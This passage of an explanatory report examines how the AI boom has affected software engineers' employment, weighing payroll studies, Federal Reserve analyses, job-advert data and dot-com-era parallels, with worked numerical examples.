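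Finance is the usual modern example because its pay rose so quickly. Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef documented the rise in the US, and other researchers found something similar in France. Hombert and Matray therefore reran their comparison without people who had started in finance. The ICT workers' loss shrank slightly, because some of the people they were falling behind worked in finance.

Measuring what engineering lost is harder. The most direct evidence that Hombert and Matray cite is a 2018 study by Nandini Gupta and Isaac Hacamo, which found that the finance boom of the 2000s drew engineers into finance and that those engineers became less likely to start companies later. The study measures one kind of loss but doesn't weigh it against what the engineers achieved in finance. Timing also mattered. Paul Oyer found that business students were more likely to become investment bankers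 if finance happened to be expanding while they were studying.

The finance case supports the claim that high pay can pull engineers away from other work, but it is weak evidence on whether an AI boom does harm, because AI researchers are trying to invent things, which is what Murphy and colleagues wanted talented people to do. Their theory is more useful for explaining AI researchers' pay. A small improvement to a model with hundreds of millions of users is worth far more than the same improvement to one bank's payment app, so a frontier lab can afford to pay much more for the person who makes it.

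### What carries over to AI

As in the 1990s, investors expect a new technology to transform the economy. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) compares their expectations with those for railways, electric power and the internet. If the French pattern holds, the AI boom will mostly redirect people at the start of their careers, and today's computer science enrolments will determine the supply of graduates around 2030. Famous companies probably strengthen the effect. Hombert and Matray cite research showing that visibly successful firms influence what students choose to study, and that pay in those firms' sector tends to be lower afterwards.

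Machine learning engineers most resemble the French ICT workers because they earn a premium for technical skills in a fast-moving field. A technique that lowers the cost of running models may be worth a great deal in 2026 and very little by 2030. The AI boom has not generally given product engineers a similar premium to lose. The cobweb cycle may be slower for AI researchers, since many have doctorates. The National Academies warned that PhDs' longer training makes forecasts of their earnings less reliable.

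The main difference is that AI can do part of the engineers' own work. The cobweb model depends on employers having no quick substitute for a graduate, but a coding agent is available immediately. This could make booms milder for engineers. Employers won't pay engineers far more than an agent costs for work it can do, so a shortage would raise pay less and attract fewer students. The National Academies described this mechanism before generative AI existed, noting that employers may replace scientists with software when scientists' pay rises relative to the software's cost.

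However, a substitute that keeps improving can also make a glut much worse. Suppose coding agents reduce what employers will pay by $20,000 while the 14,000 students in the cobweb example are at university, cancelling the original boom. They then graduate to starting pay of $84,000 instead of $104,000. If the next students go by that figure, only 6,800 enrol. Four years later they start on $112,800, unless the agents have taken over more of the work by then.

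In Ryoo and Rosen's model, students avoid the cobweb cycle by looking ahead, which is harder now than it used to be. Students today have to guess not only how much engineering work companies will want, as they did with websites and phone networks in 1998, but also which tasks will still need a person in four years. The length of task that agents can complete has been doubling within months.

After the dot-com crash, employment in French ICT began to recover in about 2005, and the people who joined in 2003–05 caught up with their peers in other sectors. New technology had made some engineers' skills obsolete, but companies still needed new engineers to work with it. Today's junior engineers can expect the same recovery only if AI creates new tasks for people at least as fast as it takes over existing ones.

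## Employment counts from payroll records and household surveys

It is too early to trace the careers that began during the AI boom, as Hombert and Matray did for the dot-com boom, so researchers count who has a job now. Payroll companies have records of the age, occupation and pay of millions of workers and can update their figures every month, but they only cover their own clients. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the US government's monthly household survey, represents the whole country but includes too few people to give reliable figures for small groups such as 23-year-old programmers. Neither source shows mass job losses from AI, but they differ more on how much harder it has become to start a career.

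### The Canaries study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to track employment before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. An August 2026 revision extends the data to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure and follows employment in each group by workers' age. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab runs a public dashboard that uses much the same method. It covers 25,000 firms, which had 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations when ChatGPT came out.

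The dashboard follows the same firms for five years, so a new client joining ADP doesn't count as job growth. This method also leaves out young start-ups, which could matter a lot for software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with firms that had entered or left the sample, and the pattern remained.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) found no economy-wide job losses from AI. Since November 2022, employment of workers of all ages has grown by 1.1% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 2.0% in the least exposed. The gap is much wider for workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment shrank by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grew by 2.0% in the least exposed.

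The best-known figure from the revision is a 19% gap between young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs and the level it would have reached if it had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that for every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, there were about 89 in June 2026 in the two most exposed groups and about 110 in the three less exposed groups. About half of the gap is an actual fall in employment, and the rest is growth that the exposed jobs missed. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

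Most of the adjustment came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. The number of workers aged 22 to 25 can fall quickly even without layoffs, because about a quarter of them turn 26 each year and employers must hire replacements to keep the number steady. However, the split between hiring and departures depends partly on whether researchers count jobs that start and end within the same quarter. Meng and Chen (2026) point out in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* that each such job adds one hire and one departure without changing employment at the end of the quarter.

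Base pay hardly diverged between jobs more and less exposed to AI. This is consistent with firms hiring fewer beginners at the usual salary, but base pay excludes bonuses and shares, so it could miss part of the adjustment at technology companies.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the age gap to the kind of knowledge a job requires. Codified knowledge is formal and documented, so people can learn it from courses, textbooks or written procedures. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, mentors and repeated experience of real situations. An engineer's codified knowledge includes the rules of a programming language and the standard ways to sort a list. Their tacit knowledge includes undocumented details, such as the fact that a particular payment system fails when two banks update their records on the same night.

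AI models learn from text, so they should be better at reproducing codified knowledge than tacit knowledge. An earlier version of the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2026), describes codified knowledge as the book-learning at the core of formal education. New graduates have mostly this kind of knowledge, while experienced workers also have tacit knowledge. In the revised study, employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge.

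Young workers' employment also fell in occupations where people mostly delegate whole tasks to AI instead of working on them together with it, based on Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude models. In slides from January 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues list software and accounting among these occupations, and give management and nursing as examples of occupations where AI mainly assists. On the dashboard, however, the delegation measure tracks young workers' employment, while the share of collaborative use has no clear relationship with it.

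The codified-knowledge explanation is plausible but hard to test separately from education. The gaps between more and less exposed young workers shrink when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for education, so part of the gap may reflect a weak market for graduates in general. But if AI replaces what people learn at university, it should hurt graduates most, and controlling for education would remove some of the real effect.

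### Software developers by age

In the January slides, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was 20% lower in September 2025 than in late 2022. In July 2026, the dashboard still showed a large fall for this group, modest falls for the next-youngest groups and growth for older developers, including a rise of more than 20% for those aged 41 to 49.

These figures compare age groups, not the same people over time. Many of the beginners hired in the 2021 boom are now in their late twenties and count in an older group, and companies have hired fewer beginners since. Starting the comparison just after a hiring boom could also exaggerate the fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the relative position of young workers in exposed occupations had already returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, but their reply covers exposed occupations as a whole, and software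 hiring had boomed more than most.

The wider pattern persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and all computer occupations, so the technology slump can't be the only cause. But this doesn't tell us how much of the fall among young developers AI caused, since the slump hit them directly. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) attributes the developers' "precipitous decline" to various factors.

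### The argument about interest rates

The main objection to the AI explanation is timing. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, found that job adverts fell more in AI-exposed occupations than elsewhere, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, they argue that rising interest rates fit the timing better than the arrival of AI models. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI tools and has an interest in the answer. However, SIEPR cites a second paper that also dates the fall in hiring to the months between the Federal Reserve's first rate rise and ChatGPT's release.

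Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in February 2026 with estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. The occupations most exposed to AI were on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates and barely exposed to AI. They then split occupations in half by sensitivity. In both halves, young workers in the most AI-exposed jobs did worse than the average young worker. This evidence is useful but not decisive, because the estimates use broad occupations and don't separate young workers from older ones.

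They also compared workers within the same firm in the same month, which removes any shock that affects all of a firm's staff equally. Suppose a firm has 100 young workers in its most exposed jobs and 100 in its least exposed, and a year later it has 80 and 90. The method counts the 10% fall in the least exposed jobs as firm-wide and links only the remaining difference to exposure. That difference is about 11%, because 80 is 11% below 90.

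With this control, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. This largely settles the dispute about 2022 and 2023 in the critics' favour, and it fits SIEPR's view that a direct effect of AI is more plausible from 2024. The relative decline grew from 13% in July 2025 to 16% by that October.

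Interest rates are a weaker explanation for the later period, because the gap kept widening until mid-2026, well after rates had peaked. The within-firm comparison still can't rule them out completely, because a rate rise may affect some of a firm's staff more than others. For example, a bank that postpones a five-year software project needs fewer new developers but just as many cashiers.

Remote work is another possible explanation. A 2026 study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, included in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary of the research, also found that the junior share of hiring fell in AI-exposed jobs, but exposure to remote work could explain the fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work and still found a gap. The two teams used different data, and neither result clearly overrides the other.

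### Reasons for caution

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive patterns, not estimates of what AI caused. Some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use. Improvements to their data also made the within-firm estimates more sensitive to the details of the method, although the direction stayed the same. The gaps are larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. That discrepancy is mostly in education, health care and public administration, so it is probably less of a problem for software than for the overall figure.

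Census Bureau data partly support the finding. Lee Tucker of the bureau found in 2026 that hiring of young workers fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, however, Tucker's adjusted figures indicate that some of these trends may have started before the release.

Meng and Chen used the same Census source to check whether the pattern is new. They took the change in employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries relative to other industries, then subtracted the same comparison for workers aged 35 to 44. On this measure, young workers in exposed industries had fallen behind by about 16% by the end of 2025. Using the same list of exposed industries, they found relative losses of 15 to 18% in the downturns of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI.

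Beginners' employment in these industries also fell in earlier downturns, probably because firms find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people, so the age gap alone is weak evidence of an AI effect. In those downturns, however, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, whereas their employment has recently held steady or grown slightly. The recent period also contained no recession, and young workers' relative loss was larger than is typical outside downturns. AI could explain these differences, but so could another shock that mainly affected hiring.

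The statistical evidence is also weaker than the headline figures suggest. When Meng and Chen randomly reassigned the exposure labels among industries in the same broad sector, a gap as extreme as the real one appeared about one time in eight. Their household-survey estimate was a 12% relative loss, but it shrank to about 2%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they gave each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

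### Counting coders at the Federal Reserve

The Canaries study compares young workers with older ones. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026), both at the Federal Reserve Board, examine whether the trend in the total number of people who program for a living has changed. They use the household survey and adjust its totals to match the government's larger survey of employers.

Crane and Soto define coders using O*NET, a Labor Department database that rates how important programming is to each occupation on a scale from 1 to 5. They include occupations that score above about 2.76, a threshold they chose to leave out managers and mechanical engineers. The database has no programming rating for software developers, and its list of their tasks suggests a low rating. Crane and Soto gave them a 4 after reading how developers describe their own work in a Census survey, where many mention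 writing code. These coders made up 3.7% of US employment in 2022. Software developers were 37% of the group, computer scientists and web developers together were a third, and computer programmers were 8%. The rest included database administrators, statisticians and physicists.

Coders are among the workers most exposed to AI. Crane and Soto compared two popular exposure measures, one based on what AI could do and one on how people use Claude. The measures differed on about half of the workers in the top fifth, but more than 98% of coders were in the top fifth on each measure.

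Growth in coder employment slowed sharply after ChatGPT's release, but the total kept rising:

| Industries | Coder growth per year before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| More than 10% of staff are coders | 6.1% | −0.1% |
| All others | 3.9% | 1.9% |

Some of this slowdown could come from trouble in the industries where coders work, so Crane and Soto estimated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of them. In an invented example, 60% of coders work at software firms and 40% at banks, and over a year the number of other staff grows by 5% at the software firms and 1% at the banks. At those rates, the number of coders would grow by 3.4% (0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1%). If it actually grows by 1%, the 2.4-point gap comes from something specific to coders.

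This control should remove the effect of industry-wide growth or decline, such as that caused by weak demand for an industry's products. Crane and Soto tested it on older cases. The results correctly showed that technology replaced part of bank tellers' work while their industry grew, and that most of the decline in sewing machine operators' employment came from the shrinking textile industry.

After this adjustment, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than before. Over three years, starting from 5.735 million coders, this comes to 5.735 million × (1 − 0.97³), or roughly 500,000 jobs. Crane and Soto warn against concluding that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, since many of the missing coders found work in other occupations, and some of those jobs may now include programming with AI. Hiring by frontier labs is too small to affect the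 total. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employed fewer than 15,000 people, and Crane and Soto calculate that even six times that number would be less than 2% of US coders.

The gap between actual and expected employment widened noticeably only in mid-2024, close to when the Canaries estimates become significant. But a statistical test for sudden changes detected one in June 2022, before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto think the test picked up the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of AI. When they widened or narrowed the definition of a coder, nearly all of the estimates stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant even with a group only 25% larger or smaller.

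A shock can also affect coders more than their colleagues without involving AI, and this weakness is harder to dismiss. For example, the change to Section 174 made it more expensive to employ software developers in the US. Crane and Soto find a similar shortfall in industries with few coders, where the tax rule should have mattered less, but they say this needs more research.

Crane and Soto's two data sources also differ on the industries that employ the most coders. The household survey figures imply that the number of other workers in those industries kept growing by more than 5% a year after ChatGPT's release. In the employers' survey, total employment in a similar set of industries fell by about 1% a year, after growing by 3.8% before the pandemic. If the employers' survey is more accurate, industry-wide problems explain more of the slowdown and AI explains less. Crane and Soto note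 that employment in these industries is about what its earlier growth would predict, which is consistent with a correction after pandemic overhiring.

Even if the whole shortfall came from AI, part of it could reflect what employers expected AI to do rather than what it was already doing.

### Why overall unemployment hasn't reacted

SIEPR's review found that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. The Budget Lab at Yale also found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment. These results are good evidence against mass displacement, but they can't rule out the Canaries finding, because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the ADP sample, and between half and two-thirds of them were in the two most exposed groups, so the 19% gap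 amounts to less than 1% of the jobs in the sample.

Unemployment by occupation is also a poor measure of how hard it is to get a first job as a developer, because the household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A computer science graduate who has never worked as a developer doesn't count as an unemployed developer, and one who settles for a job in a shop doesn't count as unemployed. SIEPR's unemployment rate for recent graduates is more informative, though it covers graduates of every subject. It reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

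### Evidence from Denmark, Britain and Sweden

The Danish evidence is the hardest to reconcile with the AI explanation. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern there as in the US, with young workers in exposed jobs falling behind. But according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI tools were replacing beginners, firms that promoted the tools should have cut back more. However, staff may use AI without encouragement, and an employer can stop hiring because of what AI might do later, even if it buys no tools now. The Danish result is therefore stronger evidence against direct replacement than against an effect of employers' expectations.

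British evidence is closer to the American findings. One study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that firms with high AI exposure had slowed new hiring, particularly for junior positions. Like the Canaries study, it measured exposure to AI rather than its use.

Swedish employment law gives firms a reason to protect their longest-serving staff. Meng and Chen cite researchers in Sweden who treat these seniority rules as a rival explanation for the age gap. If a firm has to cut jobs for any reason, the newest employees are likely to go first, and most of them are young.

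### Official counts and projections

US statistics count computer programmers separately from software developers, and confusing the two leads to some alarming headlines. Programmers write, modify and test code. Developers work out what users need and design the system, and many also write code. Programmers are now a small group. In *Computer Programmers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 121,200 of them in 2024 and projected a 6% fall by 2034. Its earlier projection was a fall of nearly 10% from 2023 to 2033, so the official outlook for programmers improved slightly despite better AI.

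In *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, updated in August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of software developers will grow 10%, from 1,717,800 in 2025 to 1,892,600 in 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations. It attributes the growth partly to demand for software for AI products, robots and connected devices, and to spending on computer security.

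The bureau has become less optimistic, though. Its previous projection, listed in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, was for 16% growth, from 1,693,800 developers in 2024 to 1,961,400 in 2034. The new figure for 2035 is about 69,000 lower than the old one for 2034. Growth of 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, roughly the rate at which Crane and Soto's broader group of coders has grown since ChatGPT's release and a fifth of that group's earlier rate.

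The bureau expects about 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers. Net growth accounts for only about 18,500 of them, and the rest replace people who retire or change occupation. If an employer fills one of these replacement openings with an experienced engineer, or leaves it unfilled, a beginner has to look elsewhere.

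## What job adverts show

Unlike payroll records, job adverts show what employers are looking for now, including how much experience they want, so a change in demand can appear in them before it reaches the employment figures. US employers advertise far fewer software jobs than in early 2022, and they have cut junior openings more than senior ones. The number of adverts has been recovering since May 2025, but hiring was still falling in the spring of 2026.

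### The rebound since 2025

The job site Indeed publishes a daily index of US software development adverts, set to 100 on 1 February 2020, just before the pandemic. The readings below come from Boot.dev's *Learning to Code in 2026* and FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, the St. Louis Fed's copy of the index. Boot.dev sells programming courses and admits that good news about developer jobs helps its business, but its figures come from Indeed. Indeed sometimes revises past readings, so small differences between readings mean little.

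| Date | Software adverts (1 February 2020 = 100) |
|---|---|
| Early 2022 (peak) | 233.8 |
| 7 February 2025 | 66.0 |
| 17 May 2025 (low) | 61.1 |
| 5 December 2025 | 67.4 |
| 1 May 2026 | 72.1 |
| October 2026 (average) | 79.4 |
| Mid-November 2026 | 81.6 |

Software adverts fell by almost three-quarters from their peak and have since risen by a third. That rise has closed about half of the gap with February 2020 but only 12% of the gap with the peak. Adverts for all US jobs were about 4% above their pre-pandemic level in October 2026. The peak is a poor guide to a normal market, because software had the biggest boom and bust in adverts of any sector, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025). By February 2025, software adverts were 34% lower than five years earlier, compared with 19% for marketing and 7% for banking and finance.

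Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research arm, reported in July 2026 that software adverts had risen by almost 15% since the launch of Claude Code in late February 2025, while adverts for all jobs had fallen by 7%. It called the timing a coincidence "that cannot be ignored" but warned that correlation isn't causation. The timing matches only loosely, because software adverts kept falling for almost three months after the launch and in December 2025 were only 2% above their level of the previous February. Most of the rise came in 2026, when agents were much better but a tax change also let companies deduct engineers' salaries again. The tax change can't be the whole explanation either, because software's share of all adverts also rose in every other large economy that Indeed examined except Germany and France.

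The occupations most exposed to AI generally lost the most adverts between May 2022 and May 2026, but gained the most in the final year. Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that AI may have begun to create demand for these jobs. A simpler possibility is that the occupations that lost the most adverts had the most room to recover.

Senior roles accounted for 71% of the net increase in software adverts between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%. The two groups overlap because some adverts are for senior AI engineers. How much faster senior adverts grew than the rest, if at all, depends on their share at the start. Suppose 1,000 adverts became 1,100, and 71 of the extra 100 were senior. If 400 of the original adverts were senior, senior adverts grew by 18% and the rest by 5%. If 710 were senior, both groups grew by 10%. Senior adverts had also fallen less in the slump.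 Indeed's *2025 Tech Talent Report* (2025) put adverts for senior and managerial tech jobs 19% below their pre-pandemic level, compared with 34% for standard and junior titles.

### New titles and mentions of AI

The 37% figure also means that nearly two-thirds of the increase came from jobs without AI in the title. Many employers who keep the old title now mention AI in the text. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 47% of Indeed's software adverts mentioned AI in April 2026. Across all technology jobs, Indeed Hiring Lab found about 45% more adverts mentioning AI at the end of 2025 than in February 2020, but 34% fewer adverts in total.

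These figures mix several changes. Some adverts are for machine learning engineers, and others are for product engineers who will add AI features to an app or use coding agents. An employer can add "AI" to an advert to attract applicants without changing the job. Indeed Hiring Lab's *job postings tracker* sorts adverts into sectors by standardised job title, so a firm that renames a post could move it from one sector to another. A rise in AI titles is therefore good evidence of what employers want to advertise, but weaker evidence of how many new kinds of job they have created.

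### Fewer junior adverts after ChatGPT

Westby and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how employers have changed the roles themselves. They used data from Lightcast, which collects online job adverts from more than 50,000 sources. The data included about 5.7 million US adverts for software developers between January 2019 and March 2025. They called an advert junior if it asked for three years' experience or less, and senior if it asked for four or more. Their main comparison is between the 12 months before ChatGPT's release and the 12 months after.

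Junior adverts fell by 14 to 15% relative to senior adverts. The gap between the two groups had shown no clear trend before November 2022, and it opened soon after. This is a relative fall, on top of a slump that hit both groups. The paper's totals and percentages for two Octobers imply roughly these numbers of adverts:

| Experience required | October 2022 | October 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
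| Three years or less | 9,190 | 2,740 | −70% |
| Four years or more | 22,550 | 9,630 | −57% |
| None stated | 13,730 | 6,550 | −52% |

The general slump was clearly much larger than the shift from junior to senior. These counts exaggerate the slump somewhat because they leave out any job title with fewer than five adverts a month in a given metropolitan area, and more titles drop below five as adverts become scarce. The table also implies that junior adverts fell by about 30% relative to senior ones. This is twice the main estimate, which averages a whole year instead of comparing two months and gives small and large groups of adverts equal weight.

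Westby and colleagues checked whether junior technical jobs had become scarcer everywhere. Mechanical engineers have similar education and pay to software developers, but their work is more physical and less exposed to AI. Junior adverts for them did not fall relative to senior ones. There was such a fall in other computing and mathematical occupations, and it was 11 to 13% larger among software developers. Together, these two falls imply a drop of about 25% for junior developers, well above the 14 to 15% in the main comparison, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size.

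Neither comparison rules out causes that mainly affected beginners in software. Firms had hired an unusually large number of software beginners in 2021, and mechanical engineering had no comparable boom to reverse. The speed of the change fits a shift in managers' expectations, or in their willingness to train people during a slump, better than it fits direct replacement by AI.

The fall was about 20% at large firms and about 13% at smaller ones, and it was somewhat steeper in the largest metropolitan areas. Westby and colleagues think large firms were better able to experiment with AI and reorganise their teams. The fall was about 20% in the industries that advertise the most software jobs, such as information and finance, and 4% in a middle group that includes health care and construction. It was 23% in the industries that advertise the fewest, but that estimate is based on very little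 data.

### Higher requirements for the same titles

The average software advert asked for 5.30 years' experience in the third quarter of 2022 and 5.64 years a year later, an increase of about four months. The average can rise because senior posts make up a larger share of adverts or because firms ask for more experience for the same job. Suppose half of all adverts are for software engineers with four years' experience and half are for principal engineers with eight, so the average is six. It rises to 6.4 if principal posts grow to 60% of adverts, or if the mix stays the same and firms start asking software engineers for 4.8 years.

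Westby and colleagues calculated that higher requirements within the same job titles would have added about 0.35 years on their own, and the changing mix of titles about 0.01. They also found that the junior share of adverts fell from 21.7% to 14.7% between October 2022 and October 2023 among employers that advertised the same title in the same area both before and after ChatGPT, so the change doesn't simply come from a different set of employers.

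However, the average experience required for a job title can rise even if no employer rewrites an advert. A firm may have two openings for a software engineer, one asking for one year's experience and the other for five. If it cancels the first, the average for that title rises from three years to five. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether firms raised their requirements or stopped recruiting beginners under a general title.

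The fall in junior adverts and the rise in experience requirements are also partly the same change. Suppose 100 adverts ask for three years and 100 ask for five. If employers change eight of the three-year adverts to four years, 92 adverts now count as junior and 108 as senior. Junior adverts have fallen by 15% relative to senior ones, although no jobs have been lost. Beginners are worse off whether employers cut junior jobs or raise requirements, but employers could lower requirements again when applicants become scarce. Westby and colleagues cite earlier research in which employers asked for more when workers were plentiful and less when the market tightened. Layoffs in technology after the boom had put many experienced engineers back on the market, so some of the rise in requirements may have had nothing to do with AI.

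The skills that junior adverts asked for also changed. Westby and colleagues projected each skill's trend from the year before ChatGPT and compared it with what happened next. Junior adverts made up a larger share than projected of the adverts asking for problem solving, communication and attention to detail, and a smaller share of those asking for AI or machine learning. In November 2023, for example, 16.7% of the adverts that asked for problem solving were junior, compared with a projected 13.1%. The projections are crude, however. For interpersonal communication, the trend line had fallen to zero, so the actual figure of 20.9% looks very surprising but may not be.

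Advert counts are stronger evidence that AI skills did not protect junior jobs. Between October 2022 and October 2024, junior adverts listing at least one AI skill fell 46%, from 1,915 to 1,029. The paper gives 86.1% because it divides by the later number. Senior adverts listing AI skills fell only 9%, from 4,338 to 3,934. These are mostly machine learning engineering skills, such as knowing PyTorch, a toolkit for building models, so the figures don't show whether being good with coding assistants helped junior applicants. The figures also end before companies began using coding agents widely.

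Wang and colleagues studied how job content changed across the whole economy in a sample of 9.4 million Lightcast adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. They had a language model list the tasks in each advert and judge which ones AI could speed up considerably. Employers reduced the AI exposure of senior adverts mainly by advertising a different mix of jobs, which accounted for about 71% of the change. For junior adverts, they changed both the mix of jobs and the tasks within them. Senior adverts were also more exposed than junior ones on average, which does not fit well with the idea that AI mainly threatens beginners, although AI cannot necessarily take over a task that it can speed up.

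### Where the Federal Reserve's economists disagree

Economists at three parts of the Federal Reserve have used Lightcast job adverts to test whether AI has reduced demand for labour, and have reached different conclusions.

The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) compares adverts in occupations with high and low AI exposure, using a score that Anthropic derived partly from how people use Claude. Adverts for exposed occupations fell relative to others, but the gap started before 2022, did not clearly widen after ChatGPT's release and stabilised after 2023. Within exposed occupations, junior and senior adverts followed broadly similar trends. The New York Fed's economists conclude that AI may have contributed to the hiring slowdown but was not the main cause.

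Dodini and Smith, in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, used the same adverts and exposure score for the Dallas Fed and found a stronger effect. They compared more and less exposed occupations within the same industry in Texas. Adverts had fallen by about 5% by the end of 2023, and 8% by early 2025, for every additional 10 percentage points of an occupation's tasks that AI could automate. Texas firms whose adverts before ChatGPT were for more exposed jobs cut their adverts by 5 to 6% by mid-2024 and by 8 to 9% by early 2026. Those firms existed throughout the period, so start-ups that never needed as many people can't explain the decline. Results for the whole US were similar, so the focus on Texas doesn't explain the disagreement.

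The method may explain part of the difference between the New York and Dallas results. If the industries that employ many exposed workers grew faster than others after 2023, perhaps because of the boom in AI investment, their growth could hide a continuing shift away from exposed jobs within each industry. The New York comparison would then show a stable gap, while the Dallas comparison, which is made within industries, would show a growing one. Comparing jobs within an industry also removes the effect of any general slump among technology companies, but not the uneven effect of interest rates on different jobs. Higher rates could still explain the early part of the Dallas decline, but its continuation into 2026 is harder to explain that way.

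Differences in method may also explain the disagreement over juniors, though nobody has tested this. The New York Fed averages over all highly exposed occupations, while Westby and colleagues look only at software developers, so a fall in junior adverts in software alone could disappear in the wider average. The New York Fed also uses Lightcast's own labels for junior and senior jobs, whereas Westby and colleagues use years of experience. If an employer raises the requirement from three years to four, Westby and colleagues count the advert as senior, but Lightcast may still label it junior. Running both methods on the same software adverts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the labels.

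In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) of the Federal Reserve Board examined whether firms and industries that use more AI advertise fewer jobs in total. They found no sign of this between September 2023 and November 2025. Taken literally, their estimates for about a million firms imply that AI adoption raised adverts by 0.04 to 0.13% in 2025, which is effectively zero.

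This is compatible with the Dallas result. Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced all Texas adverts by only 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025, because most adverts are for jobs that AI barely affects. Liu and Webber acknowledge that their total wouldn't change if a firm replaced ten adverts for junior developers with ten for sales staff. They also treat a firm as an adopter if it has previously advertised for AI or machine learning skills, but firms that recruit such specialists are probably investing and growing anyway. A company that buys coding assistants for all its engineers without mentioning AI in an advert would count as a non-adopter. Their study is good evidence that AI hasn't reduced adverts in general, but it provides little evidence about software developers.

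### Why adverts and headcounts can move in opposite directions

Some firms advertise jobs they never fill. One advert may also cover several posts, or stay online after the firm has lost interest in hiring. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that engineering openings at more than 9,000 technology companies rose by 44% after January 2024, while US firms' hiring of engineers fell by 17%. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half of the 239,000 they hired at the 2022 peak.

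Rachitsky concludes that good engineers have become harder to recruit. Employers may also have become choosier, or be in less of a hurry. The number of jobs open at any moment depends on how long firms take to fill them as well as on how many they post. If firms post ten jobs a week and fill each in four weeks, 40 are open at any time. If they then post eight a week and take seven weeks to fill each, 56 are open, so openings have risen by 40% while hires have fallen by 20%. Geography may also explain some of the actual gap between openings and hires, because Rachitsky's openings are worldwide and the hires are only in the US.

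Openings at these technology companies grew by only 2.5% in the latest year and fell between March and November 2026. Indeed's index rose strongly over the same months. Since Indeed carries adverts from all kinds of employer, much of the recent growth probably came from outside the technology sector, where banks, retailers and manufacturers also employ product engineers.

Hiring has recovered least for entry-level engineers. Boot.dev cites LinkedIn data in which 1.0 is the average hiring rate for 2016. By December 2025, the rate for all US software engineers had returned to 0.93, about the same as for the whole workforce, but the rate for entry-level engineers was only 0.78.

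The number of young developers can keep falling while adverts rise, even if firms fill most of their junior adverts. In this invented example, a group of firms starts with 1,000 developers aged 22 to 25. Each year 25% of them turn 26 and another 5% leave. In the first year the firms post 1,000 software adverts, of which 300 are junior, and fill 80% of the junior ones with people under 26. In the second year adverts rise by 15%, and 71% of the extra ones are senior, as in Indeed's breakdown.

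| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All software adverts | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| Junior adverts | 300 | 344 |
| Young developers hired | 240 | 275 |
| Young developers who turn 26 or leave | 300 | 282 |
| Young developers at the end of the year | 940 | 933 |

Junior adverts rise by 15% and the firms hire 35 more young developers than the year before, but they still hire fewer than they lose. Adverts can therefore rebound on Indeed while young workers' employment keeps falling in the ADP payroll data. The number of young developers falls further if firms make junior jobs harder to qualify for. If people under 26 fill only 70% of these jobs in the second year, because the rest go to older, more experienced applicants or stay empty, the firms hire 241 young developers and end the year with 899. To stay at 933, they would need to hire 280 a year, which takes about 350 junior adverts if young people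 fill 80% of the jobs, as before.

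## Firms that adopted AI coding tools compared with firms that had not

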